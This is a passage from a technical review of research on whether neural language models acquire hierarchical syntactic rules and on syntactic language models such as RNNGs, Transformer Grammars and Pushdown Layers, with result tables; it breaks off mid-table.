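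Some networks without trees did well only on questions. One GRU with attention scored 78% on questions but 0% on tense, so it probably had no general preference for phrase rules. Scores also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Copies of one simple recurrent network that differed only in their seed scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on questions.

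McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the architecture, at least when a model learns from text alone. Transformers at first seemed to fit this conclusion. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that Transformers without pretraining tended strongly to learn rules based on word order. They attributed the Transformer's success on grammar benchmarks to massive training sets rather than to a useful bias in its design.

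### Experience of other text

If the preference comes from massive training sets, a model pretrained on a lot of natural text should choose the phrase rule when fine-tuned on the ambiguous data. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) found that encoder-decoder Transformers did so, and that the bias came from pretraining rather than from the architecture alone. The result shows that a model can carry a preference from pretraining into a new task. It does not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because large collections of natural text may well contain the decisive questions that the fine-tuning data leave out.

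In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) tested which features of a model and its training data lead it to prefer structural rules. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 that had been pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved the results more than adding the same number of parameters by widening the layers. In their regression, depth had about three times the effect of a wider feed-forward layer and over five times the effect of larger word vectors. They suggest that more layers let a network apply more operations in succession, as building a deep tree requires.

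They also pretrained smaller models on 5 million words of speech to children and compared them with models pretrained on Wikipedia and web text. The models trained on the simpler language acquired the bias with about a tenth as much data. However, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models trained on small amounts of speech to children did not acquire the phrase rule.

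### Longer training and a different objective

Transformers can learn to prefer structural rules without pretraining. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained ordinary Transformers on only the two ambiguous tasks for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the networks had mastered the training distribution. Earlier studies had stopped once the networks reached that mastery. At that point, average generalisation scores were below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With more training, they rose to around 80%, and several networks became almost perfect. Murty and colleagues call this *structural grokking*, after an earlier finding that networks can start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

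Depth mattered here too. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each depth from two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth succeeded most often. They also measured how closely each network's computation on a sentence resembled one that combines vectors along a tree. The best-fitting tree came close to the correct one in every network, but the networks with the most tree-like computation generalised best.

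In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) identified another difference from the earlier studies, the training objective. McCoy and colleagues and Petty and Frank had trained their networks to produce an output sentence from an input sentence, but not to predict the input. Murty and colleagues had trained language models to predict every word of both. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on the same kinds of ambiguous data, with five random seeds each. Only language modelling gave high scores on all their tasks. Its scores averaged roughly 75% on English questions and tense, and at least one seed reached 100% on each task.

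The other objectives had the same 300,000 steps, so training length alone cannot explain the improvement. Ahuja and colleagues also tried different network sizes for those objectives, and the best average on English questions was 60%. A GRU trained as a language model also chose the phrase rule, which GRUs trained only to produce the output had failed to do. This undercuts McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that a network needs trees to acquire the preference, though building in trees remains the most reliable way to get it.

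A language model must also predict the statements it will copy or transform, which should help because it has to connect verbs with their subjects to predict them well. After *My unicorn who doesn't amuse the newts*, for example, the next auxiliary must be singular because *unicorn* is, even though *newts* is nearer. The model can then use the same connection to choose the auxiliary for a question.

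Ahuja and colleagues examined their networks by *pruning* them, which here means switching off some attention heads without changing any parameters. One network scored 30% on questions after 15,000 training steps. Switching off one set of its heads raised the score to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to 0%. Both pruned networks still handled ordinary test questions. The original network therefore contained both rules, which coexisted until the end of training. When the researchers added 10,000 questions that only the phrase rule could explain to the training data, no subnetwork for the first-auxiliary rule formed. Pruning untrained networks produced neither rule, so the method was not simply creating them.

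### Why a phrase rule can be simpler

A rule about the first auxiliary seems simpler than one about phrases. But a language model has to account for whole sentences, and the simplest rule for one word need not belong to the simplest grammar for all of them. Ahuja and colleagues made this precise with Bayes' theorem:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The prior p(G) is higher for a grammar G with fewer symbols and rules, and the likelihood p(D | G) is higher for a grammar that fits the training data D closely. The best grammar has the sum of log prior and log likelihood closest to zero.

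They applied this to a simple agreement task with four grammars. One has phrases, and its verbs agree with their subjects. Another builds sentences from left to right, with each verb agreeing with the latest noun. The third is a list of every sentence pattern in the data, and the last allows any type of word to follow any other. The table adds the log prior and the log likelihood for a data set with 120 sentence patterns and for one with only 12:

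| Grammar | 120 patterns | 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | −367 − 639 = **−1006** | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Left to right | −619 − 616 = −1235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 − 574 = −5141 | −281 − 30 = −311 |
| Any order | −58 − 2297 = −2355 | −51 − 121 = **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the phrase grammar scores best because it is much simpler than the left-to-right grammar (38 rules against 63) and fits almost as well. It can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, whereas the left-to-right grammar has to repeat the description in each position. With 12 patterns, this reuse saves too little, and the grammar with no structure scores best.

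Transformers behaved the same way. Those trained on the 120 patterns followed the phrase rule almost 100% of the time, and those trained on the 12 patterns showed no preference between the two rules. This explanation is attractive because it requires only sufficiently varied data and a bias towards simplicity, not a bias specific to language. But the comparison covers one task and two data sets. The hand-written grammars may also not be the simplest available, although a search for better ones gave broadly the same results.

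### Which sentences matter

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed the copying items but kept the ambiguous questions the same. They trained every version from the same 50 random seeds. When the copying items contained no relative clauses after the subject, all 50 networks failed to learn the phrase rule. When every copying item contained one, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Such sentences are *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause interrupts the main clause, and only in them can a verb be far from its subject.

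In the earlier successes, the networks were therefore applying evidence from one part of the language to another. The training questions left the choice of rule open, but the copying items in the same data gave evidence that English has nested phrases. Qin and colleagues compare this to the linguist David Lightfoot's (1989) proposal that children can learn a rule from simple sentences if the rest of what they hear is rich enough. They also conclude that simple sentences alone do not produce a preference for phrase structure without a stronger bias in the architecture.

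Variety mattered as well as type. Qin and colleagues changed the number of different syntax trees among the centre-embedded copying items:

- With fewer than 5 trees, the networks memorised the patterns and could not extend the rule to new ones.
- With 5 to 20, their test scores swung up and down during training.
- With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the phrase rule.

They measured the swings with the average change in accuracy between checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps. A network that stayed at 100% would score 0, and one that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6. In mixtures of centre-embedded and simpler copying items, every network with a stable score ended at either 0% or 100%. The average accuracy of such a group can be misleading, because an average of 75% may come from three networks that learned the phrase rule and one that learned the other rule.

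Researchers have found a few other ways to get models to learn the phrase rule. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) cite work by Yedetore and Kim (2024), who also trained their models on representations of sentence meaning. DuSell and Cotterell report success in their own work with networks that contain a stack, a memory suited to nested phrases.

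### From one language to another

The networks described so far learned a language of about 75 words. Yamaguchi and colleagues used real text to test whether a preference for phrase rules carries over from one language to another. They trained small GPT-2 models on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on 50 million tokens of English. They removed from this English text the sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and its verb, along with deeply nested ones. Such sentences made up half of the first-language text in one condition and none of it in the other.

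The table shows the percentage of English minimal pairs about agreement that the models got right, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would give 50%.

| First language | No evidence for the phrase rule | Evidence in the first language only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.5 |

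The models learned little about agreement without direct evidence, even from 50 million tokens of real text, and evidence in another language helped only slightly. On a smaller benchmark of natural sentences, the gain from German disappeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave every English word in the second phase a new code, so that the two phases shared no vocabulary. With this change, even English evidence improved performance in English by only 0.8 points, although the grammar was identical. When the phases shared 1,000 tokens, the full gain returned.

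This suggests that the models had tied the rule to particular words and had not learned it as a general principle about phrases. But the test was harsh, because the researchers froze the Transformer layers during the second phase, so the models could not adapt their processing to the new codes.

### Impossible languages

Researchers can also ask whether a model learns some languages more easily than others. Linguists call a language *impossible* if it breaks a constraint that they believe all human languages obey. An example would be a language that negates every sentence by putting *not* after the third word, since the rule counts words and ignores phrases. Some critics argue that if a model learns such a language as easily as English, it is too unlike people to be informative about human language.

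Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, altered English text to create a set of impossible languages and trained several GPT-2 models from scratch on each, to allow for random variation. According to Futrell and Mahowald, who are among the study's co-authors, every impossible version was harder for the models to learn than English. The authors attributed the gap to biases that suit the structure of language, whether or not those biases are specific to it. They used only one architecture and started only from English. Some altered languages might also be harder because scrambling word order can make text less predictable for any learner.

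Bowers and Mitchell argue that only two of the impossible languages were harder to learn than English, and that the models' learning can be explained without any linguistic bias. In a 2026 reply to them and other commentators, Futrell and Mahowald say that this misdescribes the findings. They also reject the assumption behind the criticism, that a useful model must be unable to learn impossible languages. Musso and colleagues (2003) found that people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald consider it more informative to know which altered languages are hard for a model, and why, than whether it can learn them.

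### Innate grammar after the experiments

McCoy and colleagues reported results that fit the nativist view. They took these to suggest that children's preference for phrase rules requires explicit reference to hierarchical structure, and that children must have biases about which trees to build. They did not claim that the trees themselves are innate, since a child might work them out from intonation or meaning. They also warned that people may share knowledge between constructions more readily than networks do, which would let children learn from indirect evidence.

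Futrell and Mahowald take the later experiments to show that networks can do this as well. They cite Ahuja and colleagues' finding that networks trained as language models learned the phrase rule from the same data that had led earlier recurrent networks to the word-order rule. In their view, language models show only that the necessary biases need not be absolute or specific to grammar, not that children lack innate biases. They describe these biases as soft preferences, such as one for patterns in which words that predict one another stand close together.

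Some of their critics doubt that this distinction is useful. Rawski and Heinz point out that every learner has hard limits, because it can only consider a fixed class of hypotheses, and that a bias that depends on a particular architecture is specific to that architecture. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this makes the terms trivial. A large network could represent a vast range of rules, and its preferences mostly determine which of them it chooses.

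The experiments support Futrell and Mahowald's narrow point that a network can come to prefer phrase rules without syntax trees or any component designed to build them. But this preference is much less dependable in networks than in children, who all seem to reach the same rule. Networks that differ only in their random seeds can learn opposite rules, and they need the right mixture of sentences to learn the phrase rule at all. The training data in the successful experiments were also very unlike a child's experience. Murty and colleagues' and Ahuja and colleagues' networks went through their artificial sentences dozens of times.

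The preference for phrase rules might also reflect something like the grammar that nativists describe. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, McCoy (2026) argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models may have learned the kind of formal structures generative linguists propose, and say that proof of this would be a striking victory for those linguists. But they do not count the models' success alone as such a victory, because the models come from the rival usage-based tradition. Murty and colleagues found that the best networks compute in the most tree-like way, which is some evidence for McCoy's view, though the networks were small and trained on artificial sentences.

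## How does a model generate syntax trees along with words?

In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the networks that reliably chose the phrase rule received a correct tree for every sentence. A language model cannot receive a tree for text it has not yet written, so a syntactic language model predicts the tree and the words together.

### Recurrent neural network grammars

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, introduced a design that later syntactic language models have adapted. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) builds a sentence with three kinds of action. It can open a phrase with a label such as NP, generate a word, or close the phrase it opened most recently. It keeps unfinished work on a *stack*, a list in which it can add or remove items only at the end. For *The hungry cat meows*, the stack develops like this, with a bar between separate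 items:

| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| open S | (S |
| open NP | (S \| (NP |
| generate *The*, *hungry*, *cat* | (S \| (NP \| The \| hungry \| cat |
| close | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) |
| open VP | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP |
| generate *meows* | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP \| meows |
| close | (S \| (NP The hungry cat) \| (VP meows) |
| close | (S (NP The hungry cat) (VP meows)) |

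When the network closes the noun phrase, it replaces *The*, *hungry* and *cat* on the stack with a single vector for the whole phrase, a step called *composition*. Two LSTMs each read the label NP and then the three words, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and the network combines their final states into that vector. Earlier models used hand-written rules to represent phrases, as *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (2016) points out, whereas an RNNG learns from data what information to keep. The network then chooses its next action using separate summaries of the stack, the words so far and the actions so far.

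Dyer and colleagues trained RNNGs on about 950,000 words of English news with human-annotated trees, and on a Chinese collection of similar size. The perplexities on test sentences were:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 169.3 | 255.2 |
| LSTM trained on words only | 113.4 | 207.3 |
| RNNG, as first published | 102.4 | 171.9 |
| RNNG, corrected | 105.2 | 148.5 |

The first results came from faulty code. The program read each phrase's label a second time instead of its last part, so it composed *the hungry cat* from *NP, the, hungry, NP*. Fixing this greatly improved the Chinese perplexity and made the model better at choosing correct trees in both languages, but its English perplexity got slightly worse. The faulty English model had beaten the LSTM even though its phrase vectors left out the last part of each phrase. It still had a separate record of all the words,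 so the fault did less harm than one might expect, but the result still suggests that composition may not have been the main source of the improvement in English, and that predicting the brackets was already useful.

RNNGs can also work as parsers. Dyer and colleagues compared the model with a version that sees the whole sentence in advance and predicts only the tree. The model that also generates the words found better trees, scoring 93.3 against 91.7 on English, where 100 means every phrase is correct. They took this as evidence that generative models use small amounts of data more efficiently. But RNNGs proved hard to train on large corpora, and researchers turned to Transformers.

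### Writing a tree as a sequence

A Transformer needs no stack to predict a tree if the tree is written as a sequence. Sartran and colleagues credit this approach to Choe and Charniak (2016). For *Cats chase mice*, this *linearised tree* is the familiar seven-token sequence:

```
(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)
```

The model should give some probability to *Cats* after `(S`, to `(VP` after *Cats*, and to *chase* after `(VP`. Deleting the brackets from the finished sequence leaves ordinary text.

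Some models write each closing bracket twice:

```
(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)
```

The sequence now has nine tokens. Longer sentences grow by similar factors. A collection of BBC news that Wang and colleagues used for training had 0.80 billion tokens with words alone, 1.96 billion with single closing brackets and 2.54 billion with doubled ones.

The brackets could give the model extra supervision during training, since it has to learn where phrases begin and end to predict them. They could also narrow down the next word when the model writes a sentence. After `(VP`, for example, the next word is likely to be a verb or an adverb. Sartran and colleagues think these effects are why tree sequences can improve perplexity even in an ordinary Transformer that is free to ignore the structure.

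### Transformer Grammars

Sartran and colleagues' *Transformer Grammar* composes phrases as an RNNG does, but without an extra network. It does this by changing the *attention mask*, the table that determines which earlier tokens each position may use. In an ordinary language model, each position may use all earlier tokens.

A closing bracket has two jobs, and this is why the model needs two copies. The first copy attends only to the parts of its own phrase and turns them into one vector. Because it has no access to the rest of the sentence, it is in a poor position to predict what comes next, so it makes no prediction. The second copy attends to everything currently on the stack and predicts the next token. Here is the whole process for *Cats chase mice*:

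| Current token | Earlier tokens it can attend to | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| (S | none | Cats |
| Cats | (S | (VP |
| (VP | (S, Cats | chase |
| chase | (S, Cats, (VP | mice |
| mice | (S, Cats, (VP, chase | VP) |
| VP), first copy | (VP, chase, mice | none |
| VP), second copy | (S, Cats, first VP) | S) |
| S), first copy | (S, Cats, first VP) | none |
| S), second copy | first S) | next sentence, if any |

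From the second `VP)` onwards, no token can attend to *chase* or *mice* directly, so any information the model uses about them must come from the vector at the first `VP)`. Sartran and colleagues call this a bottleneck and intended it to force the model to learn informative phrase vectors.

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the bottleneck should make agreement easier. When the model predicts *are*, it can attend to `(S`, the vector for *The keys to the cabinet*, and `(VP`. It cannot attend to *cabinet*, so the singular noun next to the verb cannot directly bias the prediction toward a singular verb. But it cannot attend to *keys* either, so it will get the verb right only if the phrase vector records that the phrase is plural.

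Since the training trees are known in advance, a program can compute the entire mask before training and the Transformer can process all the positions in parallel. This makes Transformer Grammars much faster to train than RNNGs. But each layer passes information up only one level of the tree, so a word nested ten phrases deep needs at least ten layers to affect the vector for the whole sentence. Sartran and colleagues used 16 layers.

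### From trees to the probability of a sentence

Let x be a sentence, y one of its trees, and a₁, …, a_T the tokens of the linearised tree. The model's probability for the sentence together with that tree is the product of its predictions:

p(x, y) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1})

Suppose the model gives the seven tokens of *Cats chase mice* the probabilities 1, 1/1000, 1/2, 1/500, 1/20, 1/2 and 4/5. Their product is 2 × 10⁻⁸. (The first copies of the closing brackets in a Transformer Grammar predict nothing, so they add no factors.)

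A sequence-only model gives p(x), the probability of the words alone. To get the same quantity from a syntactic model, one has to add up p(x, y) over all the possible trees:

p(x) = Σ_y p(x, y)

*She saw the man with the telescope* has two sensible trees, but the model also gives some probability to absurd ones. There are infinitely many of these, because a noun phrase can consist of just another noun phrase, and so on without limit. For some older grammars, a program can efficiently add up the probabilities of all the trees by reusing partial results. This method does not work here because every prediction depends on the full history of words and brackets.

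Dyer and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling. They trained a parser that assigns each tree y a probability q(y | x), drew trees from it, and averaged p(x, y) / q(y | x) over them. Dividing by q corrects for the parser proposing some trees more often than others. The estimate can be too high or too low.

Sartran and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of 300 different trees from a parser, and Wang and colleagues later used the same method. Leaving trees out can only lower the sum, so the reported perplexity is an upper bound on the true one. With invented numbers, suppose the model gives the telescope sentence a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹² with one tree, 3 × 10⁻¹² with the other, and almost nothing with the rest. The perplexity of its seven words is then (9 × 10⁻¹²)^(−1/7), or about 37.8. If the parser had proposed only the first tree, the result would have been 40.1.

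In a whole document, the probability of a sentence also depends on the trees of all the sentences before it. Ten earlier sentences with 300 trees each would give 300¹⁰ combinations, so researchers keep only the most probable tree for each earlier sentence. Wang and colleagues point out that the chosen trees might predict the next sentence better than an average over all possible trees would. A document perplexity computed this way is therefore not strictly an upper bound, although several papers describe it as one.

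Scoring a model on the SG suites requires the surprisal of a word in the middle of a sentence, before the model has generated the rest of the tree. The usual solution is *word-synchronous beam search*, which keeps up to 300 partial trees for the words so far, extends each one until it includes the next word, and only then compares them. Comparing sequences of equal length would favour those with many brackets, because brackets are much easier to predict than words.

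### How much the trees and the mask each contribute

Sartran and colleagues compared a Transformer trained on words only, the same Transformer trained on tree sequences with ordinary attention, and a Transformer Grammar. They trained each from 100 random starting points, using 1 million words of annotated news and then a news corpus of about 40 million words with parser-made trees. The models for the larger corpus had 252 million parameters. The table gives average scores, with SG scores for 31 of the suites:

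| Model | Perplexity, 1M words | Perplexity, 40M words, single sentences | Perplexity, 40M words, documents | SG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 62.6 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| Tree sequence, ordinary attention | 61.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Transformer Grammar | 61.8 | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

Training on tree sequences raised the score on the SG suites by almost 11 points, and the mask added a little over two more. The mask helped most with licensing, where one word can appear only if another is in the right structural position, as with *ever* and a negative. On suites that test whether a model predicts a main clause after a subordinate one, the words-only model already scored close to 100%, because the opening word of the subordinate clause signals that a main clause will follow.

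Sartran and colleagues also compared their models with much larger ones trained only on words. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 79.5 on the SG suites, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, scored 79.7. Both were trained on far more text than the Transformer Grammar but scored lower, so in 2022 scale alone had not been enough to match it on this test.

The correct trees were essential. Sartran and colleagues trained further models on sequences with the same words but altered trees. In one version every tree branched to the left, in another every tree branched to the right, and in a third they reversed the structure of each tree and kept the words in order. Reversing the tree of *the blue bird sings* gives `(S (VP the VP) (NP blue bird sings NP) S)`, which treats *the* as a verb phrase. The SG scores were:

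| Trees used in training | Tree sequence, ordinary attention | Transformer Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| From the parser | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Always left-branching | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| Always right-branching | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Reversed | 57.3 | 53.9 |

Every model with altered trees scored below the words-only model's 69.5, even though its sequences contained as many brackets as the real trees, so the extra tokens alone cannot explain the gain. Bad trees also hurt the Transformer Grammar more, which is expected because its mask forces it to follow them.

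The clearest weakness of the Transformer Grammar was its perplexity on documents, which was 19% higher than the tree-sequence model's. When a sentence ends, the mask hides all its words and leaves one vector, so the model has to predict the tenth sentence of an article from nine vectors, one for each earlier sentence. News articles repeat names and unusual words, which an ordinary Transformer can copy from earlier in the text.

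To test this explanation, Sartran and colleagues compared the log probabilities that the two kinds of model gave to the same words. The Transformer Grammar's were lower by 0.05 on frequent words, 0.24 on moderately common ones and 0.55 on rare ones. The gap was also larger for words that had last appeared in an earlier sentence (0.29) than for words that had already appeared in the current one (0.10). These factors explained only a few per cent of the variation between individual words, but both results fit the explanation. A 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports it. In their models with 100 million parameters, removing the rule that hides a phrase's parts after composition lowered document perplexity from 16.4 to 14.7, the same as for a tree sequence with ordinary attention.

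### Dependency trees

Constituency trees require labels for phrases and vectors for units that are not words. Dependency trees need neither, and they resemble attention more closely because both link one word to another. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) adapts the method to dependency trees.

Their model also has three actions. It can generate a word, or it can link the two most recent words that do not yet have a head, with either the later one as the head (a left arc) or the earlier one (a right arc). For *Cats chase mice* it proceeds as follows:

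1. Generate *Cats*, then *chase*.
2. Add a left arc, which makes *Cats* depend on *chase*.
3. Generate *mice*.
4. Add a right arc, which makes *mice* depend on *chase*.
5. Add a right arc from an artificial starting symbol to *chase*, the main word of the sentence.

This makes six tokens, or nine when each arc is repeated for the same reason that closing brackets are repeated in a Transformer Grammar. The first copy of an arc attends only to the two words it joins and computes a new vector for the head. The mask then hides both old vectors. After step 2, a single vector represents *chase* together with its subject and takes the place of *chase* on the stack.

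Zhao and colleagues trained models of 252 million parameters on the same 40 million words of news as Sartran and colleagues, with trees from an automatic parser. They scored single sentences, again adding up 300 trees for each:

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 14.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Dependency sequence, ordinary attention | 14.4 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| Dependency Transformer Grammar | 14.9 | 76.1 | 83.9 |
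| Transformer Grammar with phrases | 18.4 | 73.5 | 82.5 |

Part of the perplexity gap between the last two rows may be an artefact. There are far fewer unlabelled dependency trees than labelled constituency trees, so 300 dependency trees probably cover more of the total probability. The SG score for the phrase-based model also comes from Sartran and colleagues' experiments.

The mask helped on the SG suites and hurt on BLiMP, and Zhao and colleagues give an example of each effect. With ordinary attention, the model preferred *like* to *likes* in *The manager to the side of the architects likes to gamble*, apparently because of the plural *architects*. The masked model had already folded *to the side of the architects* into *manager* and chose correctly. But BLiMP also tests knowledge of meaning, and the mask can hide a word needed to judge the sentence. *No actor arrived at at most six lakes*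 is unacceptable because *at most* does not fit under a negation. By the time the masked model reaches *at most*, it has folded *no* into *actor* and can no longer attend to *no*.

The masked model's advantage on the SG suites was also fairly narrow. Both models were right on 616 of the 842 items and both were wrong on 100. The masked model alone was right on 69, and the other model alone on 57. Trees from a more accurate parser also made little difference, improving perplexity from 15.1 to 14.9 and the BLiMP score from 76.0 to 76.1.

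### Sixteen ways to compose a phrase

Researchers had by now proposed several kinds of composition, and each paper used its own trees and training methods. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, reduced the differences to four choices and tested all sixteen combinations:

- The trees can keep their natural shape or be *binary*, so that every phrase has exactly two parts. In a binary tree, *gave the dog a bone* becomes *gave the dog* plus *a bone*.
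- The sequence can include opening brackets (top-down) or leave them out (bottom-up). Bottom-up, the binary tree of *Cats chase mice* is `Cats chase mice ) )`, since each closing bracket joins the last two parts. For trees that are not binary, the model also has to predict where the phrase began.
- The main Transformer can compute the phrase vectors itself, as in a Transformer Grammar, or a small separate network can do so. The separate network came from GPST, a model that learns its trees without a parser.
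- After composition, the mask can hide a phrase's parts or leave them accessible.

All the models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and trained on the same 40-million-word news corpus, with parser-made trees that had no phrase labels. The perplexities are for documents. These are the most informative results:

| Model | Perplexity | SG score |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.31 | 64.1 |
| Tree sequence, no composition | 19.97 | 73.1 |
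| Binary, bottom-up, separate network, parts hidden | 24.15 | 82.4 |
| The same with parts accessible | 20.51 | 80.1 |
| Not binary, top-down, main Transformer, parts hidden | 22.30 | 75.6 |
| The same with parts accessible | 18.11 | 78.1 |
| Not binary, bottom-up, separate network, parts accessible | 23.85 | 40.8 |

All sixteen variants had a worse perplexity than the model trained only on words, but twelve had a much better SG score. The other four, which used a separate network on non-binary trees, scored between 40.8 and 51.9, far below the words-only model's 64.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this small network could not handle phrases with varying numbers of parts. When every phrase had exactly two parts, the same network produced four of the five best SG scores. A syntactic bias can thus lower the SG score if the model cannot compute with the structure it receives.

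Hiding the parts of a phrase made perplexity worse in all eight comparisons. It improved the SG score by 0.7 to 2.3 points for every kind of binary tree, which fits Sartran and colleagues' idea that this bottleneck helps a model learn phrase structure. With non-binary trees, it did not help consistently, and it lowered the score in both cases where the main Transformer did the composing.

Some of the apparent benefit of composition came from the shape of the trees. The tree-sequence model in the table used non-binary trees. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on binary trees, still without composition, its SG score rose from 73.1 to 78.6 bottom-up and 78.1 top-down. The four binary bottom-up models with composition scored between 77.5 and 82.4, from about one point below to about four points above the binary bottom-up model without composition.

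They also repeated the test with meaningless trees, to see whether a longer sequence alone would improve the score. Models trained on trees that always branch to the left or always to the right scored 54.2 and 42.5 on the SG suites, with perplexities of 21.93 and 21.22, respectively. Both did worse than the words-only model. This agrees with Sartran and colleagues' result, but a wrong tree may harm a model in ways that outweigh the benefit of extra computation. For example, a left-branching sequence starts with one opening bracket for every word but the last, so the model has to fix the length of the sentence before generating any words. Meaningless pause tokens are a fairer control because they extend the computation without imposing a structure.

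Zhao and colleagues then trained ten of the models further on two tasks, writing one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and continuing everyday dialogues. The scores, called ROUGE, measure how many words and word sequences the output shares with a human reference:

| Model | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 18.82 | 10.38 |
| Tree sequence, no composition | 20.88 | 11.04 |
| Four variants with parts accessible | 20.29 to 20.81 | 9.51 to 10.59 |
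| Four variants with parts hidden | 16.02 to 18.07 | 8.72 to 9.23 |

The plain tree sequence did best on both tasks, and composition did not improve the results. Hiding the parts of phrases hurt performance, probably because a summary has to reuse names and other words from the article. The words-only model received only the article's text, while the tree models also received the parser's trees for it, which may partly explain their better summaries.

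Generation is also slow. The words-only model took 5.6 milliseconds per token, the tree-sequence model 50.9, and the variants with composition between 26 and 84. The syntactic models are slower because they have to write brackets as well as words and follow several possible trees at once. Special attention masks add to the computing time because they usually rule out FlashAttention, software that speeds up ordinary attention. This is one reason Wang and colleagues scaled only tree sequences with ordinary attention to a billion parameters.

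### The order of the tree

All these models finish one phrase before starting the next, so they write the first words of a sentence without knowing its overall shape. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Does Traversal Order Matter?*, compared this *depth-first* order with two others. For *Keys to cabinets are lost*, the three orders are:

```
Depth-first:      (S (NP Keys (PP to cabinets PP) NP) (VP are lost VP) S)
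Breadth-first:    (S (NP (VP S) Keys (PP NP) are lost VP) to cabinets PP)
Production-rule:  (S (NP (VP S) Keys (PP NP) to cabinets PP) are lost VP)
```

The *breadth-first* order goes through the tree one level at a time. The sentence's noun phrase and verb phrase therefore appear at the start, but the words come out scrambled as *Keys are lost to cabinets*. The *production-rule* order also lists all the parts of a phrase together, but then completes each part before moving on to the next. This keeps the words of this sentence in order, but it can scramble others, because a word that follows a smaller phrase inside a larger one is generated before the words of the smaller phrase. In both new orders, the model often has to delay composition because it reaches a phrase's closing bracket before it has generated everything inside.

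Liu and colleagues trained models with about 109 million parameters on the same news corpus. They combined each order with binary and natural trees, with and without labels, and with three kinds of attention. The best result for each order was:

| Order | Perplexity | BLiMP | Summaries (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 21.90 | 69.43 | 18.26 |
| Depth-first | 20.57 | 72.77 | 21.78 |
| Breadth-first | 22.11 | 71.21 | 21.94 |
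| Production-rule | 20.38 | 71.86 | 22.17 |

The production-rule order did slightly better on perplexity and summaries, and the depth-first order did slightly better on BLiMP. Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing the overall structure early helps a model write text, while strictly nested composition helps it on grammar tests. This conclusion needs more evidence, because the two orders differ by less than one point on every measure and the paper gives a single score for each model. The choice of trees could matter more. Binary trees with labels produced perplexities between 30 and 37, because the model had to predict a label for every artificial phrase that the binary split creates.

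The tree models beat the words-only model on nearly all the summaries, but only seven of the 36 had a better perplexity, and eight of the 27 tested on BLiMP scored lower. Liu and colleagues' claim that the tree models clearly won on every evaluation is therefore too strong. Even the seven with better perplexity might not have beaten a stronger baseline. On the same test documents, the words-only model in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 comparison reached a perplexity of 17.31, well below the 20.38 of the best tree model here.

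## Can trees guide a model that outputs only words?

Writing a tree into the text makes sequences longer and generation slower. It also adds symbols that an existing model was not trained on, which makes it harder to build on that model.

Other researchers leave the vocabulary unchanged and keep the tree out of the text. In some designs, the model still predicts a tree as it generates words, but stores it separately and uses it to adjust attention. In others, researchers use trees only during training, as an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), and the result is an ordinary language model. Both approaches keep sequences short, make generation faster, and let researchers add structure to an existing model.

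### Recording how deeply each word is nested

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced a Transformer's attention layers with layers that keep a record of the tree built so far. This record, called a *stack tape*, stores each word's depth in the phrases built so far as a number. A word that does not yet belong to any phrase has depth 0.

For each new word, the model makes an extra prediction. It can *shift*, which leaves the new word on its own, or *reduce*, which joins it to an earlier phrase and closes everything in between. Every join adds 1 to the depth of all the words in the resulting phrase. The subject of *The keys to the cabinet are lost* develops like this:

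| New word | Decision | Phrases so far | Depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | shift | The | 0 |
| keys | reduce with *The* | [The keys] | 1, 1 |
| to | shift | [The keys] to | 1, 1, 0 |
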